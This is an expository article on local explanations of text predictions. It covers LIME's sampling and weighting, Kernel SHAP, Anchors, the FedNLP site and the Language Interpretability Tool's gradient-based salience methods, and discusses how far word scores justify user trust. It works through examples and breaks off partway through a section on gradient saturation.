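# Local explanations of text predictions: LIME, the Language Interpretability Tool and user trust

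## What a local explanation is and when it justifies trust

A local explanation of a text prediction is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular text, usually in the form of a score for each word. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is an algorithm that calculates these scores from how the model's output changes when words are removed. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) is an interactive program that displays scores from several methods and lets users edit the text and rerun the model. Both belong to explainable AI, a field whose researchers often give user trust as a main reason for their work, but the scores alone do not justify trust.

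Suppose a bookseller uses a classifier, a program that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. One review reads, "Bought this on Kindle for a long flight. The plot drags, the ending is dull, and the whole thing was a waste of an evening." The classifier outputs "negative" with a probability of 0.91, and the screen highlights "drags", "dull" and "waste" in red. The employee takes these words to be the reasons for the label.

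The classifier is a black box to her. She can see the text and the label, but the computation in between is hidden from her or too complex to follow. The red words come from a separate procedure that someone ran on the finished model, which makes the explanation post-hoc. It is local because it concerns only this review; a word that matters a great deal here may matter little to the classifier's behaviour overall. The coloured text is a salience map, which displays an attribution, a set of scores, one for each word or token (the unit, often a piece of a word, into which a model splits text). Here "waste" might score 0.34, "dull" 0.25 and "drags" 0.11, with everything else close to zero. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, defend such scores as the right tool for finding which input words mattered to a prediction, but they concede that a bag of separate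 word weights is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. The bookseller's employee needs to trust the prediction before she forwards this review to the publisher as a complaint, and her manager needs to trust the model before he lets the classifier sort every review that arrives.

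The usual evidence for trusting a model is its accuracy on examples held back from training. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because real data may differ from the held-back examples, and because the training data and the held-back examples may share a clue that will be absent in use. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the label. A model that relies on the number will score well on the test but be useless in a clinic. People are unlikely to notice this from the predictions alone, but an explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons would reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose explaining each prediction to the person who must act on it, and a well-chosen set of predictions to the person who must judge the model.

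The same explanation can affect the two decisions differently. If the screen had highlighted "Kindle" instead, the reason might be that buyers of the electronic edition complained more often in the training data and the classifier picked up the pattern. "Kindle" would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. The review really is negative, so accepting the label would do the employee no harm. Her manager would have reason for alarm, though, because the classifier might well label the next happy Kindle reader's review negative too.

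### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Suppose the classifier actually depends on "Kindle". Deleting that word lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.91 to 0.35, while deleting "drags", "dull" and "waste" together barely changes it. The display with those three words is then plausible but unfaithful, because a human reader would have relied on them and the classifier relied on something else. The display with "Kindle" is faithful but implausible, and an employee who saw it might well conclude that the explanation software was broken. If a better classifier did depend on the three words,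 the first display would be both plausible and faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst explanation may be one that is plausible but doesn't reflect how the model works. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its forecast. An unconvincing explanation would at least make the judge cautious.

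They also conclude that people cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Such inspection measures plausibility instead, and so does comparing the highlighted words with those human annotators marked as important, because the annotators marked the words a model ought to use.

Faithfulness, on this view, is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means the two will always disagree on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of inputs. LIME uses a standard of the second kind, local fidelity, which requires only that the explanation match the model's behaviour near the text in question. *Natural Language Autoencoders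 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also takes the graded view for explanations that put a model's internal activations into words.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in engineering psychology. Accidents in which crews left a faulty autopilot or navigation system in control partly prompted the review. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which means using the system or going along with its output.

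The attitude influences the behaviour without settling it. An employee with four hundred reviews to clear before lunch may accept every label from a classifier she thinks poorly of. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention saving time and reducing workload among the things besides trust that lead people to rely on a system. (Some philosophers use "reliance" in another sense, for the confidence one has in a stool, to which nobody attributes intentions. In experiments on AI advice it means the behaviour.)

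*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) follows recent experiments in defining over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By this demanding standard, a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system is merely complying, even though she will get good results.

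Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short. Trust is more specific when it follows the capability of a particular function, or of the system at a particular moment, instead of an overall impression. If the bookseller's classifier gets nine labels in ten right, an employee who trusts it to about that extent is well calibrated, but she may still have no idea which label in ten is wrong. A local explanation is supposed to provide that information, so it has to make her trust more specific, and a general increase in confidence would not help her find the wrong labels.

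In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) hold that trusting an AI model always means trusting it to keep some contract, such as "the labels will be correct" or "the model will not discriminate by race". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does.

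Their example is a polished interface. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and a polished interface, so the two tend to go together. A user who trusts the model because of its interface has unwarranted trust, even if the model is excellent. Her trust might be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its level matches the model's quality, but the match is luck and would not hold if the model changed.

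Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model worse or better while changing nothing else, and measuring trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. Salience maps need this test because a map that highlights sensible-looking words might reassure people just as much when the model is bad. Distrust can also be warranted, so an explanation that makes people wary of a poor model is useful. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues add that trust exists only where there is risk. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where a wrong answer has no consequences for them, measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

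### From word scores to justified trust

The case for local explanations rests on an idea that Ribeiro and colleagues state briefly. People usually know something about the subject matter, and if they understand the reasoning behind a prediction they can use that knowledge to accept or reject it. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe much the same route under the name of intrinsic trust, which a person gains only by comprehending the model's true reasoning and finding that it matches their own prior idea of good reasoning. Spelled out for word scores, the argument runs:

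1. The scores are faithful to what the model used.
2. The user reads the scores correctly.
3. The user knows which reasons are good ones for the task.
4. The user therefore accepts the model's right predictions and rejects its wrong ones.

For reasons given below, the last line doesn't follow from the other three, even though the "therefore" makes it look as if it does. It needs its own evidence.

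Whether the scores are faithful depends on the model and the scoring method, so researchers can study it without involving users. Mathematicians can work out what scores a method gives for a model whose formula they know. Experimenters can train a model with a planted shortcut, so that they know what it depends on, and check whether the method detects the shortcut.

Explanations are harder to read correctly than they look, even when the scores are faithful. Bastings and Filippova distinguish how much changing a word would change the output from how much the word as it stands contributed to the output. Some methods measure the first and some the second, but the colours on the screen look the same. Someone who sees three red words may infer that the model ignored the rest, when the software only displays the top three. She may also take a fact about this review for a rule about all reviews.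 A single score for "dull" doesn't show how the model treats "dull" after "never". The evidence on how well people read explanations comes from tests of simulatability, in which they try to predict the model's output on a given text. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues regard this as a useful proxy but warn against depending on it alone, because people can predict a model well by using a cue that will be missing from later texts.

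Whether people know what counts as a good reason for a prediction depends on the task. Nearly everyone knows that "dull" is a fair reason to call a review negative and that the number of commas is not. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor who sees that a model diagnosed flu because of sneezing and headache, with the absence of fatigue counting against it, and who can weigh those reasons. A lay person is less able to judge the same list. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues point out that on a task requiring expert knowledge, even a small and perfectly transparent model gives a lay user no basis for intrinsic trust, since she has no prior idea of what its reasoning should be. Studies that ask people to choose the better of two models from their explanations, or to strike out words a model should not use, bear on whether people know the good reasons. A difficulty for the whole argument is that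 people know these reasons best on tasks they could do unaided, such as telling whether a short review is negative, where they have the least need to trust a model.

A prediction can be wrong even when the reasons for it are good. Consider the review "I expected a dull waste of an evening and could not put it down." A classifier may label it negative because of "dull" and "waste". The scores are faithful, the employee reads them correctly, and both words are normally excellent reasons, but the label is wrong. In the Kindle case, the reason was bad but the label was right. So someone who accepts predictions only when the reasons look good will accept some wrong predictions and reject some right ones, and how often this happens has to be measured. The relevant experiments give people a mixture of right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations, and record separately what they do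 with each. Questionnaires about trust cannot replace that record because, as Raees and Papangelis note at the start of their review, trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

Success in such an experiment would not show that the scores are faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept correct predictions more often and do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning. This trust might even pass the causal test for warrant, since it would fall if the model made more mistakes. Anyone who wants to know how the model reasons, as well as which labels to accept, has to test faithfulness separately.

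### End users and practitioners

Which of the two a person wants to know depends mostly on their role. An end user, such as an employee, a doctor or a judge, acts on predictions, while a practitioner builds or tests the model. Bastings and Filippova note that papers on explanation seldom specify which of them the explanation is for, and they think the implied audience is usually a model developer. A developer cares mainly about faithfulness and less about plausibility, because a model that needs repair may well work in ways that no person would find natural.

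The practitioner can also handle a doubtful explanation better than the end user can. If the screen highlights "Kindle", she can treat that as a hypothesis and test it by deleting the word, trying fifty other reviews that contain it and checking how often it occurs with each label in the training data. If the score is misleading, she loses an afternoon. The end user typically has one text, one display and a decision to make, and can't retrain the classifier. Even a faithful highlight leaves the end user unsure what to do, because it is a reason to doubt the classifier but doesn't show whether this particular label is wrong. A tool can therefore help people who debug a model but be useless or even harmful to people who act on the model's output.

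End users may still benefit indirectly. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues note that an expert's opinion of a model's reasoning can give non-experts a sound basis for trusting the model, if the expert is also trustworthy. The bookseller's employee might then do best without highlighted words, using a classifier after someone else has fixed its Kindle problem.

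## How LIME explains one text prediction

The scores on the bookseller's screen could have come from LIME. It sends many altered copies of the review to the classifier, records the probability the classifier returns for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the word scores. LIME needs no access to the classifier's code or internal numbers.

### From a text to word scores

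The review of the dull book has 22 distinct words, ignoring capitals. LIME represents it as a row of 22 ones, where 1 means a word is present and 0 means it is absent. Ribeiro and colleagues call this an interpretable representation. A person can understand it even if the classifier converts the text into something unreadable, such as word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words).

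LIME then makes perturbations, which are copies of the review with some words missing. There are more than four million ways to delete words from this review, so LIME takes a sample. For each copy, it picks a number from 1 to 22, all equally likely, and deletes that many words at random. One copy might read "Bought this Kindle for long flight plot drags ending dull thing was evening", and another only "on waste of". LIME runs the classifier on each copy and records the predicted probability of "negative".

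LIME gives a copy with few deletions a weight near 1. A copy that has lost nearly all its words gets a weight near 0 because it shows little about how the classifier treats the full review. LIME then chooses a small number of words, K, for the explanation. Finally, it fits the surrogate, a linear model that estimates the probability of "negative" by adding a constant and the coefficients of the chosen words still present in the copy.

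If the coefficient of "waste" is 0.34, removing the word lowers the surrogate's estimate by 0.34. The classifier's probability may drop by more or less than that, depending on how closely the surrogate approximates the classifier.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a single minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the text, f is the black-box model, and f(x) is the probability it assigns to the label being explained. G is the family of simple models that LIME may use, and g is a member of G. L measures how badly g approximates f near x, where πₓ defines what counts as near. Ω(g) measures how complex g is. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes L + Ω(g).

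For text, g is linear. It multiplies each entry in the row of ones and zeros, written z′, by that word's coefficient and adds up the results (the software also adds a constant). Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so in practice it is just a limit on the length of the explanation. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

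The sum runs over all the altered copies. Each copy appears as a text, z, which goes to the black box, and as a row of ones and zeros, z′, which goes to the surrogate. The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

D is a distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the width of the kernel. The weight is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A small σ makes it fall quickly, so only close copies get much weight.

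For text, D is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows of numbers. If a fraction t of the distinct words is missing, the distance is 1 − √(1 − t). Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the weight therefore depends only on how many distinct words are missing. Deleting "dull" takes the review as far from the original as deleting "an" does, although a human reader would hardly notice the loss of "an".

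Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them approximately with Lasso, a regression method that pushes the coefficients of less useful words to zero. They then fit the weights of the chosen words by ordinary least squares.

"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges two drawbacks of LIME. If the model is strongly non-linear even for small changes to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Some behaviour also cannot be explained in the chosen representation. The paper's example is a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain. A text classifier that reacted to reviews typed entirely in capitals would be a similar case, since the remaining words are still in capitals whichever ones LIME deletes.

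### What the software does by default

The LIME package's documentation lists the defaults for text as 5,000 samples, a kernel width of 25 and at most 10 words in the explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau explain that the code multiplies the cosine distance, which is at most 1 here, by 100, so a width of 25 is equivalent to 0.25 on the original scale. The code's kernel also has twice the squared width in the denominator, whereas the kernel in the LIME paper has σ².

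With these settings, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. Because every number of deletions is equally likely, about half the copies have lost more than half their words. "Local" is a rather loose description of this neighbourhood, because a copy missing half its words still counts half as much as the original.

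The code also selects words differently from the paper. By default, it adds words one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits a model on all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau treat the penalty as negligible when there are thousands of samples and only a few dozen distinct words.

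By default, LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, so in "a good plot, a good cast, and no good reason to finish it" the three uses of "good" share one score. An alternative setting scores each word position separately and replaces hidden words with a placeholder. The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order, which include most neural language models. Separate scoring is the default in DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the same code, so two programs that both offer LIME can give different scores for the same text and classifier.

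So can two runs of the same program, because the samples are random. A copy of the LIME repository on uithub includes a test that explains one document with two different random seeds and passes only if the explanations differ. (Another test checks that they match when the seed is the same.)

### Worked example: "not bad"

In this invented example, a sentiment classifier gives the text "not bad" a probability of 0.8 of being positive. It gives "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.4 and an empty text 0.6. A two-word text has only these four versions, so they don't need to be sampled at random, and each can be counted once in the sum for the weighted loss above.

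If all four versions have equal weight, the best-fitting surrogate is

g = 0.375 + 0.25 · not − 0.05 · bad

where each word stands for 1 if present and 0 if absent. Now let the weights be 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each one-word version and 0.25 for the empty text, so that closer versions count for more. The best fit becomes

g = 0.20 + 0.40 · not + 0.10 · bad

The score for "bad" has changed sign, although the classifier and the text are the same. The table shows how closely each surrogate matches the classifier. The error is the classifier's probability minus the surrogate's estimate.

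| Text | Classifier | Estimate, equal weights | Error | Estimate, closer versions count more | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.575 | +0.225 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.625 | −0.225 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| empty | 0.6 | 0.375 | +0.225 | 0.2 | +0.4 |

When "not" is present, adding "bad" raises the probability by 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.8. When "not" is absent, adding "bad" lowers it by 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.1. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for "bad", so the word's score is an average of these two effects. With equal weights, the score is (0.4 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.05. With the unequal weights, the pair of texts containing "not" counts twice as much as the pair without it, so the score is (2 × 0.4 − 0.5) / 3 = +0.10.

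The sign of the score for "bad" depends on how fast the weights fall with each deletion. Here each deletion halves the weight. If each deletion multiplied it by 0.8 instead, the score would be exactly zero.

A third number is available without any surrogate. Deleting "bad" and nothing else takes the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, a fall of 0.4. This doesn't contradict the other two numbers, because it answers a different question:

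- The fall of 0.4 is the effect of removing "bad" from this exact text.
- The score of −0.05 is the average effect of "bad" over all four versions, counted equally.
- The score of +0.10 is its average effect when versions closer to the original count for more.

Users can mistake one of these numbers for the answer to another of the questions. For example, someone who reads "bad: −0.05" might expect the text to become slightly more positive without the word, then delete it and find that the probability halves.

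The errors in the table show that any single score for "bad" leaves something out. The classifier treats "not" and "bad" together differently from either word alone, and neither surrogate has a term for the combination. Giving more weight to versions closer to the original text reduces the error on that text from 0.225 to 0.1 but increases the error on the empty text.

Making the neighbourhood even smaller would not solve the problem. As the weights of the shortened texts shrink towards zero, with the empty text's weight shrinking fastest, the scores approach +0.7 for "not" and +0.4 for "bad", which are the effects of deleting each word on its own. The surrogate is then nearly exact on the original and the one-word texts, but it estimates a probability of −0.3 for the empty text. It also does not show that "bad" is a negative word whenever "not" is missing.

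Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the sampled copies and showing the result to the user. The package calculates R², the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces. In the example, R² is 0.24 with equal weights and 0.49 with unequal ones, and either would be a good reason for caution. But according to the code on uithub, the package's standard web display includes only the class probabilities, the word weights and the highlighted text, so an end user who sees only that display cannot tell how closely the surrogate imitates the classifier.

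The sign can also change on a real document. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME on one with a range of kernel widths, and the score for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. The developers of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, warn that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

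### A shortcut in the newsgroups data

Despite these difficulties, LIME can expose problems that are hard to see any other way. In the best-known case, from the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The posts came from 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. The classifier labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly.

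They then explained one of its predictions with LIME. The most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

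The 94% score did not reveal this because the held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same headers. A blog post in the LIME repository describes a similar experiment with a different classifier, a random forest, which scored 92.4%. In that experiment's test set, "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the posts, and only two of those were about Christianity, so a classifier could score higher by using the word as a shortcut.

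To test the original classifier on other data, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class. Its accuracy on them was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained a version after removing many of the misleading words from the training data. That version scored lower on the held-out newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Someone choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

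The LIME explanation gave people a reason to suspect "Posting". Without it, nobody would have had much reason to count that word in particular. But one explanation covers only one post, so it could not have shown how common the word was or how unevenly it was distributed. Counting the word in the training data showed both, and the web pages showed how much the problem mattered.

The scores also worked as intended in the random-forest example. The classifier gave one post a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and LIME assigned 0.14 of that to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", another header word. Subtracting both gives 0.31, and the blog post reports that the classifier's actual output was close to this after the two words were removed. The header words apparently contributed more or less independently, unlike "not" and "bad", so the sum of their scores described their combined effect well.

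### Choosing examples that represent the whole model

The bookseller's manager needs more than one explanation to judge the classifier, but he has no time to read a thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues propose submodular pick, a method for choosing which ones he should read. It favours explanations that contain words important across many reviews and avoids ones that repeat what he has already seen.

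The method first runs LIME on a large set of texts and puts the scores in a table, with a row for each text and a column for each word. A word's overall importance is the square root of the sum of its absolute scores down the column:

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

where Wᵢⱼ is the score of word j in text i. The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. A word counts once however many of the chosen explanations contain it. The manager sets a budget, B, the number of explanations he is willing to read, and the method looks for the B texts with the greatest coverage.

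Suppose the manager will read two of three explanations, each for a different review. The first contains "waste" and "dull", the second contains "waste", "dull" and "drags", and the third contains only "Kindle". If every score is 1, "waste" and "dull" each have an importance of √2, or about 1.41, and "drags" and "Kindle" each have an importance of 1. The method starts with the second explanation, for a coverage of 3.83. The first would add no new words, so the method next picks the third, which shows the manager the shortcut.

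Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable for large collections, so the method works greedily, as in the example, adding the text that increases coverage most at each step. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a text adds less coverage as the set grows. For such functions, the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

That guarantee applies to how well the selection covers the words that LIME found. If LIME's scores are wrong, the selection will reflect those errors. A shortcut that affects few reviews will also have low importance, so a small selection may leave it out. By default, the package explains a random sample of 1,000 texts and returns five. With 5,000 altered copies of each text, the classifier has to make five million predictions.

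### Kernel SHAP and Anchors

LIME's kernel is a reasonable guess at what "close" should mean, but a different kernel may give a different explanation, as the "not bad" example shows. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead derive the weighting from conditions they think the scores should meet. Their framework is called SHAP, and the version that reuses LIME's regression is Kernel SHAP.

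It approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff fairly among the players who produced it. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. If the text is built up one word at a time, a word's Shapley value is the change in output when that word is added, averaged over every order in which the words could be added.

In "not bad", adding "bad" after "not" raises the output by 0.4, while adding it before "not" lowers the output by 0.5. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.05, and the value for "not" is +0.25. LIME gave the same scores with equal weights, though the two methods generally give different scores for texts of more than two words. Even here, their constants differ. SHAP starts from the output for the empty text, 0.6, and 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.05 is exactly 0.8, the classifier's real output for "not bad".

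This property, local accuracy, requires the scores and the starting value to add up to the prediction. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies it as a difference between SHAP and the original LIME, whose equal-weight surrogate gave 0.575 for the same text. However, matching the full text exactly makes SHAP less accurate on the single words. Its formula gives 0.55 for "bad" alone and 0.85 for "not" alone, each 0.45 too high.

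To obtain Shapley values from a regression, Kernel SHAP drops LIME's complexity penalty and replaces the exponential kernel. For a text with M words, a copy that keeps s of them gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from M. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the surrogate to be exact on both. In between, it is highest for copies that keep either nearly all the words or hardly any. With ten words, a copy with nine of them or only one gets 0.1, and a copy with five gets about 0.0014. LIME would give a one-word copy almost no weight. Kernel SHAP needs it, because a Shapley value includes the word's effect when it arrives first.

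The 2024 review *Additive-feature-attribution methods* credits Lundberg and Lee with proving that no other choice satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions, missingness and consistency. Missingness requires a score of zero for an absent feature. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Anyone who accepts these conditions can use Kernel SHAP without having to choose an arbitrary kernel width. Kernel SHAP still gives only one number per word, so it cannot show that "bad" supports a positive prediction after "not" but counts against it otherwise.

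*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses rules instead of scores. In its example, a neural network labels "This movie is not bad" positive, and the explanation is the rule that a text containing both "not" and "bad" gets a positive label. A rule counts as an anchor if the prediction stays the same in at least 95% of the altered texts that satisfy it, which is the required precision. A rule's coverage is the share of all altered texts to which it applies, and the method chooses the sufficiently precise rule with the widest coverage.

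The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everything. At each step, it adds the word that gives the highest estimated precision, and it stops when the rule is precise enough. In the four-version example above, with a probability over 0.5 counting as "positive", a rule with only "bad" or only "not" is right half the time, while a rule with both words is always right. The rule with both words records the combination that a linear surrogate averages away.

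Anchors also avoids the broken sentences that LIME creates by deleting words. It replaces words with random ones of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings, so that the altered texts are coherent and of the same length.

Ribeiro and colleagues mainly criticize LIME, their own earlier method, because users cannot tell how far an explanation extends. LIME gives "not" a positive score in "This movie is not bad", so a reader might well conclude that "not" is a positive word for this model, but it isn't in another sentence from their example. An anchor has clear limits because it applies only to texts that contain all its words. However, when a prediction is close to the boundary between labels, an anchor may be long or cover very few texts. It also doesn't show how much each word mattered.

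### LIME for end users: FedNLP

*FedNLP* (Lee, Youn and colleagues, 2021) describes a website that uses LIME to explain its predictions. It is intended for people in fields such as finance and accounting who have little or no programming experience. The site analyses speeches, minutes and other communications from the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, and predicts whether the bank will lower, maintain or raise its main interest rate. End users had asked how to trust a prediction model and its results, so the site uses LIME to show the ten words that contributed most.

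Lee and colleagues offered two models: FinBERT, a neural language model adapted to financial text, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and needs much less computation. XGBoost used word frequencies as its input. The models had almost the same test accuracy, 0.72 for FinBERT and 0.73 for XGBoost, but XGBoost detected all three classes, while FinBERT detected only "maintain". LIME highlighted different words for the two models even when their predictions agreed, and FinBERT's words included more financial jargon.

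The FedNLP site explains predictions from XGBoost, which Lee and colleagues say they chose because of the computation involved. LIME runs the model on every altered copy of a document, so explaining a slow model's prediction can take a long time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop, while a large image network's took about ten minutes. Choosing XGBoost and delivering the results more efficiently cut the wait on FedNLP from ten minutes to 30 seconds.

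Ten minutes is a long time to wait for an explanation, so the decision to explain XGBoost instead of FinBERT is understandable. XGBoost was arguably also the better model to explain, since it could at least recognise a rise or a cut. The demonstration page, however, shows FinBERT's prediction in one panel and LIME's explanation of XGBoost in another. Each panel names its model, but the names may mean little to an accountant, who could take the highlighted words as the reasons for FinBERT's prediction. The two models may agree on the label while depending on different words. Lee and colleagues interviewed prospective users before they built the site, but they do not report testing whether the highlighted words helped anyone decide which predictions to trust.

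## How the Language Interpretability Tool is used to inspect a text model

When Ribeiro and colleagues saw "Posting" among LIME's top words, they still had to count the word in the training data and try the classifier on other texts to learn how much it mattered. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) lets users do much of this work on one browser page. They can read the word scores for a text, edit the text, rerun the model and check a group of similar texts without writing new code for each step.

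### What LIT does

Google released LIT as open-source software in 2020. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) explain that they built it because some existing tools calculated only overall metrics, others explained only single predictions, and switching between them or adapting research code could take days.

A user starts LIT with a short Python script that loads one or more models and a dataset. The interface is a web page of linked panels, called modules. A searchable table lists the texts, and a plot places texts close together if the model represents them similarly. Other modules display predictions, metrics such as accuracy, and salience maps from several scoring methods, including LIME. If the user selects a cluster in the plot, the metrics table shows accuracy for those texts alone. The user can save the selection as a slice, a named subset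 of the data.

She can also edit any text, add the new version to the dataset, and see the two predictions and maps side by side. She can use the same view to compare two models on one text. *Components and Features*, the user guide by PAIR (the Google research team behind LIT), lists several generators that make edits automatically. The word replacer makes substitutions such as "great" to "terrible". HotFlip searches for the smallest token replacements that change the prediction, and Ablation Flip does the same by dropping tokens.

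LIT accepts almost any model that Python can call, but what it can display depends on what the model returns. LIME needs only predictions, while the other salience methods need some of the model's internal numbers, which the practitioner has to write code to supply. If she gives LIT only a file of stored predictions, she can't use LIME or editing, because both run the model on new text.

LIT got its current name, the Learning Interpretability Tool, with version 0.5 in December 2022. PAIR's *Releases* explains that the tool had come to support images and tables as well as language. That version could handle up to 100,000 examples, compared with about 10,000 in 2020. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes a module that PAIR later added for text generated by language models.

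The official repository, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, calls LIT a research project "under active development by a small team". The latest release, 1.3.1, dates from 20 December 2024, according to Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), a copy of the package's index entry. The Python package page, PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still offers that version. Nearly two years without a release suggests that development has slowed, but the developers put new code on a separate branch first, so the release dates may understate their work.

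### Scores from gradients

LIME scores words by deleting them, while LIT's three other methods for text classifiers use gradients. A neural language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. For each of these numbers, the gradient measures how fast the model's output would change if the number increased slightly.

Let xᵢₖ be the k-th number in the embedding of token i, and let ŷ be the output to explain, usually the score of the predicted class. The simplest method, gradient norm, measures the overall size of the token's gradient:

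sᵢ = √( Σₖ (∂ŷ/∂xᵢₖ)² )

Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the results:

sᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂ŷ/∂xᵢₖ

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose the embedding of "dull" has two, 1 and −2, with gradients of 0.3 and 0.4. The gradient norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and gradient times input is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The gradient norm can't be negative, so it measures how sensitive the output is to the token but not which way the token pushes the prediction. Gradient times input can be negative, and PAIR take a negative score to suggest that the prediction would be stronger without the token. That would be exactly true if the model were linear and an embedding of zeros were the same as no token.

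Integrated gradients, the third method, doesn't look only at the text as it stands. It starts from a baseline, typically an embedding of zeros for every token, and moves in a straight line to the real embeddings, collecting gradients on the way. Adapted from the formula in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), a token's score is

IGᵢ = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢₖ dα

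where F is the model, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs. LIT approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at 5 to 100 steps along the line.

### Gradient saturation

The extra computation is worthwhile because a plain gradient can make an important word look irrelevant. For example, a classifier might compute its score for "negative" as f(x) = min(1, x), where x is the number of negative words in the review. A review containing "dull" and "waste" has x = 2, where the function is flat and the gradient is 0. Gradient norm and gradient times input (2 × 0) are therefore both 0, even though removing the two words would lower the score from 1 to 0.

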